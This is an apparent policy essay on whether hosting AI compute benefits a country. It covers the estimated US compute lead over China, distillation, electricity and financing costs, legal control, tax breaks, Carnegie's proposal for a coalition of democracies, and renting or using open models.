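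Most AI research doesn't seem to need a supercomputer. Only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using one. That figure comes from a keyword search that finds 62 to 70% of cases, so the true share may be around 1.5%.

A better test would compare applicants who barely won time on an oversubscribed public machine, such as Isambard-AI, with those who barely missed it. The two groups should be much alike, so a later difference in their results would probably be due to the compute. To test whether the machine's location matters, a separate study would need to compare researchers with time on a domestic machine to similar researchers with equal time on a foreign one.

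### What a sixteenfold lead is worth

The evidence that compute improves models is stronger, because developers can train the same kind of model with more or less compute and compare the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has estimated what this means for the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports the estimate in three steps:

1. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, including the chips Chinese labs rent abroad.
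2. Given how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead for the Chinese labs.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. This lets the developer skip what may have been a great deal of expensive trial and error in training the other model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

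The predicted gap of about 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Another check on the 13-month figure is how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. A lab with one sixteenth of its rival's compute can match the rival's model once the requirement has halved four times. Egan cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the requirement every eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Californian AI safety institute MIRI, measures how much compute later models needed to reach the same scores and finds much faster progress.

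| Fall in the compute needed | Time to match a rival with 16 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Half every eight months (Egan) | 32 months |
| 16-fold a year (MIRI, median) | 12 months |
| 20-fold a year (MIRI, forecast for the next year) | 11 months |
| 60-fold a year (MIRI, weighted average) | 8 months |

IFP's figure is near the lower end of this range. MIRI's rates may already include gains from distillation, so it would be wrong to halve those delays again. Such estimates are also rough, as IFP's earlier figures show. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that the United States had a 10-fold compute advantage and a lead of about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven. The total was 15 months, whereas IFP's current figure is 13 months despite a larger compute advantage.

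IFP's estimate concerns the compute that labs can use, wherever it is, so moving chips that Chinese developers already rent abroad into China would not change the result. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.3 months. Chinese developers rent about a third of the compute they use for frontier training, and at that rate losing it would set their models back by roughly two months.

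A country's total compute also affects more than its best model. Export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than they affect a single training run, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A country with few chips can use them all to train one competitive model, but it then has little compute left for experiments or serving users.

### Five ways hosting could help

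Those who favor hosting compute expect it to help local developers in several ways. Each would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | How it would help | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or surer access | Developers pay less, or keep their compute when foreign suppliers cut others off | Lower local prices, or local projects that continue through a cutoff |
| Legal control in a crisis | The government can keep chips running or reassign them | A host that did this with a foreign-owned site |
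| Skills and suppliers | Workers and companies learn from the site | Staff moving to local AI developers, or more start-ups after a site opens |
| Tax revenue | The government can pay for research and compute | Extra AI spending from the taxes a site pays |
| Bargaining power | The host can demand chips, models or reserved compute | Concessions that similar countries without compute didn't get |

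### Cheap power saves little

Cheap electricity has little effect on the price of compute, although it is often a country's main argument for hosting AI chips. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Each country's production cost depends on its hardware, electricity and data center construction. The model adds a cost for network delays and a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost a buyer attaches to relying on a country it doesn't trust.

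Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost of producing compute, and its price is similar everywhere. Production costs therefore differ by only 12 to 20% between countries, and a modest premium for the risk of buying abroad can cancel the savings. If a foreign country produces compute 15% more cheaply than the buyer's own country, but the buyer adds 20% for risk, the foreign compute effectively costs 0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02 times as much as compute at home.

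Financing affects the cost of a GPU-hour more than electricity does. Lokshin calculates that a locally financed operator pays an extra $0.29 per GPU-hour if its cost of capital is 10 percentage points higher than a hyperscaler's. That is about four times the spread in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, and more than a quarter of the $1.06 per hour that India's public pool charged for an H100 in 2025.

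Investment across countries fits the model. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer but has only 5 megawatts of data center capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment despite middling costs. This offers some support for the model, but the model is a calibrated calculation, and other differences between the countries could also explain the pattern.

Even if the data center's owner passed on the full 20% saving, a local developer could buy only a quarter more compute for the same money. By IFP's conversion, that is worth about one month of progress.

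### Surer access and legal control

The recent limits on renting to Chinese companies show that developers can lose access to compute they rent abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Zhipu's access would have been more secure with equally good chips in China, but US rules also keep those chips out of the country.

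The same restrictions have left Asian data centers with spare capacity, according to Bloomberg, which makes it possible to test whether hosting gives local developers better access. If it does, they should now be renting more chips or paying less for them. If the chips stay idle, the host countries probably lacked money or developers able to use them.

A government also has more legal power over chips on its own soil. It can inspect a site, tax it, and require its owner to keep data in the country or work with local partners (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment). Military and intelligence agencies have the strongest reason to want compute hosted at home, because a foreign provider could cut them off when they most need the service.

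But a foreign government often has authority over a site too. Yi, Nie and colleagues examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies, which must also obey US law, operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a model running locally soon falls behind if its foreign developer stops updating it. A host that took over such a site could run an open model on it, but would still need replacement chips from abroad. Data centers on the host's own territory may also be unsafe in a war, as the strikes on those in the UAE showed.

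### Skills and tax revenue

Hosting teaches people to build and operate data centers. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, counts this expertise among the few benefits that come directly from hosting. But maintaining cooling systems in Johor doesn't teach someone to train a language model, and the tenants' engineers can do that training from Beijing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think compute may attract researchers, whose breakthroughs then attract more investment. This is still a hypothesis, and it seems more likely to hold where the researchers can use the chips.

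Tax revenue could matter a lot if AI replaces workers, because governments would lose income tax and need to collect more from companies. But governments often give up much of this revenue to attract data centers. India offers a 20-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate could save an eligible 100-megawatt AI site more than half a billion dollars. At the $1.33 per GPU-hour that companies charged in the first round of India's public scheme, $500 million would buy about 376 million GPU-hours, around 14 times India's known awards to researchers and start-ups.

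The tax break may cost the country less than $500 million, since the developer might have built elsewhere without it. But a country that wants more AI development could probably get more for its money by subsidising users directly.

### Could a host act like an oil producer?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large compute hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC. They argue that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would probably give a country or bloc influence if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

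Malaysia has such a share, but the threat would be hard to use. Unlike oil left in the ground, which keeps much of its value, chips become outdated within a few years, and the United States could refuse to replace them. At the current growth rate of world compute, a year without new chips would reduce Malaysia's share from 4.7% to 1.8%. Malaysia would also harm its reputation with every other tenant.

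So far, the United States has mostly been the one putting pressure on countries that host compute. Malaysia introduced its chip export permits because the United States wanted them, and the UAE promised to invest in American data centers to get chips. Both governments got something in return for cooperating, but neither is known to have won concessions by threatening to shut down a site.

Other parts of the supply chain may offer more leverage than hosting compute. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, China refines about 90% of the rare earth minerals that chips and data centers need, and has already restricted exports. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that the leading chip factories can't do without, which would give the Netherlands leverage even if it hosted no AI chips.

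### Carnegie's case for building together

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build compute in one another's countries. They think the United States can't meet the world's demand alone, because grid connections are slow, local opposition is growing, and some customers need data centers nearby or have to keep data in their own country. Gulf countries have money and fast approvals, but together they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also worry about the Gulf's ties to China and the risk of war.

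The United States, India and the main US allies together have nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and more than China. A coalition of these countries would be a loose network without a treaty. Its members could approve each other's projects faster, invest together in critical minerals, and share safety research and incident reports. One argument for the coalition is that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents, and that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

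The paper supports its advice with a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, the data center would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime.

| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

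Governments can therefore attract companies by speeding up permits and grid connections, without large subsidies. Before accounting for the war with Iran, the estimated time for a site to start running was about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries and had the worst returns. The study suggests that governments offer faster approval in exchange for clean power, grid investment or tax commitments. A government that wants domestic AI development could also ask for a share of the compute.

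Cheap power is secondary in both the Carnegie and World Bank models, but the main emphasis is on speed in Carnegie's and on trust in the World Bank's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of Carnegie's ten countries are rich ones that American and European buyers already trust, while the World Bank's 85 include many that those buyers don't.

Whether a coalition would increase total compute depends on whether electricity or chips are scarcer. If American developers have chips waiting for electricity, as Microsoft's chief executive has said of his company, sites in Canada or Australia would bring more chips into use. If chips are the main constraint, an allied site would mostly use chips that would otherwise have been installed elsewhere. Carnegie's model measures returns to the data center's owner, so it can't show that a site in Australia would lead to better Australian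 AI. If American companies own and use most of the new sites, the coalition might strengthen democracies as a group but leave many members in much the same position as Malaysia.

Members would also have to agree on what to host in each country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests deciding this separately for different assets and kinds of work. For instance, a partner might host services for its hospitals before it hosts the training of the most advanced American models.

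### Renting, specialising and using open models

The main argument for renting compute is that a country with few AI developers can buy only what people use. Isambard-AI costs about £1.26 per GPU-hour if its chips run all the time. At the roughly 20% utilisation of India's public pool, each GPU-hour used would cost £6.30. A government can rent a few hundred chips for a year, see how many good projects apply, and build later if demand is steady. But rental prices can rise and the supplier's government can end access, so a country may still want some domestic machines for sensitive data and emergencies.

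Specialising means putting effort into a part of AI where the country already has an advantage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the industry's supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centers. Swiss companies supply nine of them, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one element linked to its companies and four on its territory. The report warns that neither having companies linked to an element nor having it on national territory gives a government control by itself.

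Liu and Turobov also reviewed 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references concerned just four elements, one of which was hosting and data rules. A third of the elements got no mention. Some governments may therefore be competing for data centers while neglecting industries in which their countries are harder to replace.

*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries other than the United States and China coordinate what they specialise in. It cites EuroHPC, the body behind JUPITER, as a precedent for pooling what each country does well. Members would depend on one another, so the arrangement would need the same trust that, according to the World Bank model, is missing between many buyers and sellers.

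Anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it, which avoids the cost of training a general-purpose model from scratch. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Small teams can also reproduce some discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a group of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

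The country would still need compute to run these models for its own users, and the supply of good open models isn't guaranteed. Many of the best come from Chinese developers, who rely partly on rented Nvidia chips and on distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that, as both become harder to get, Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Middle powers that depend on them would fall behind too, even if their own access to compute didn't change.

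Egan thinks the United States should help partners get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier compute. A hospital that wants to read scans faster would probably benefit more from a good application than from a nearby data center it can't use, though a defence ministry might reasonably want both.
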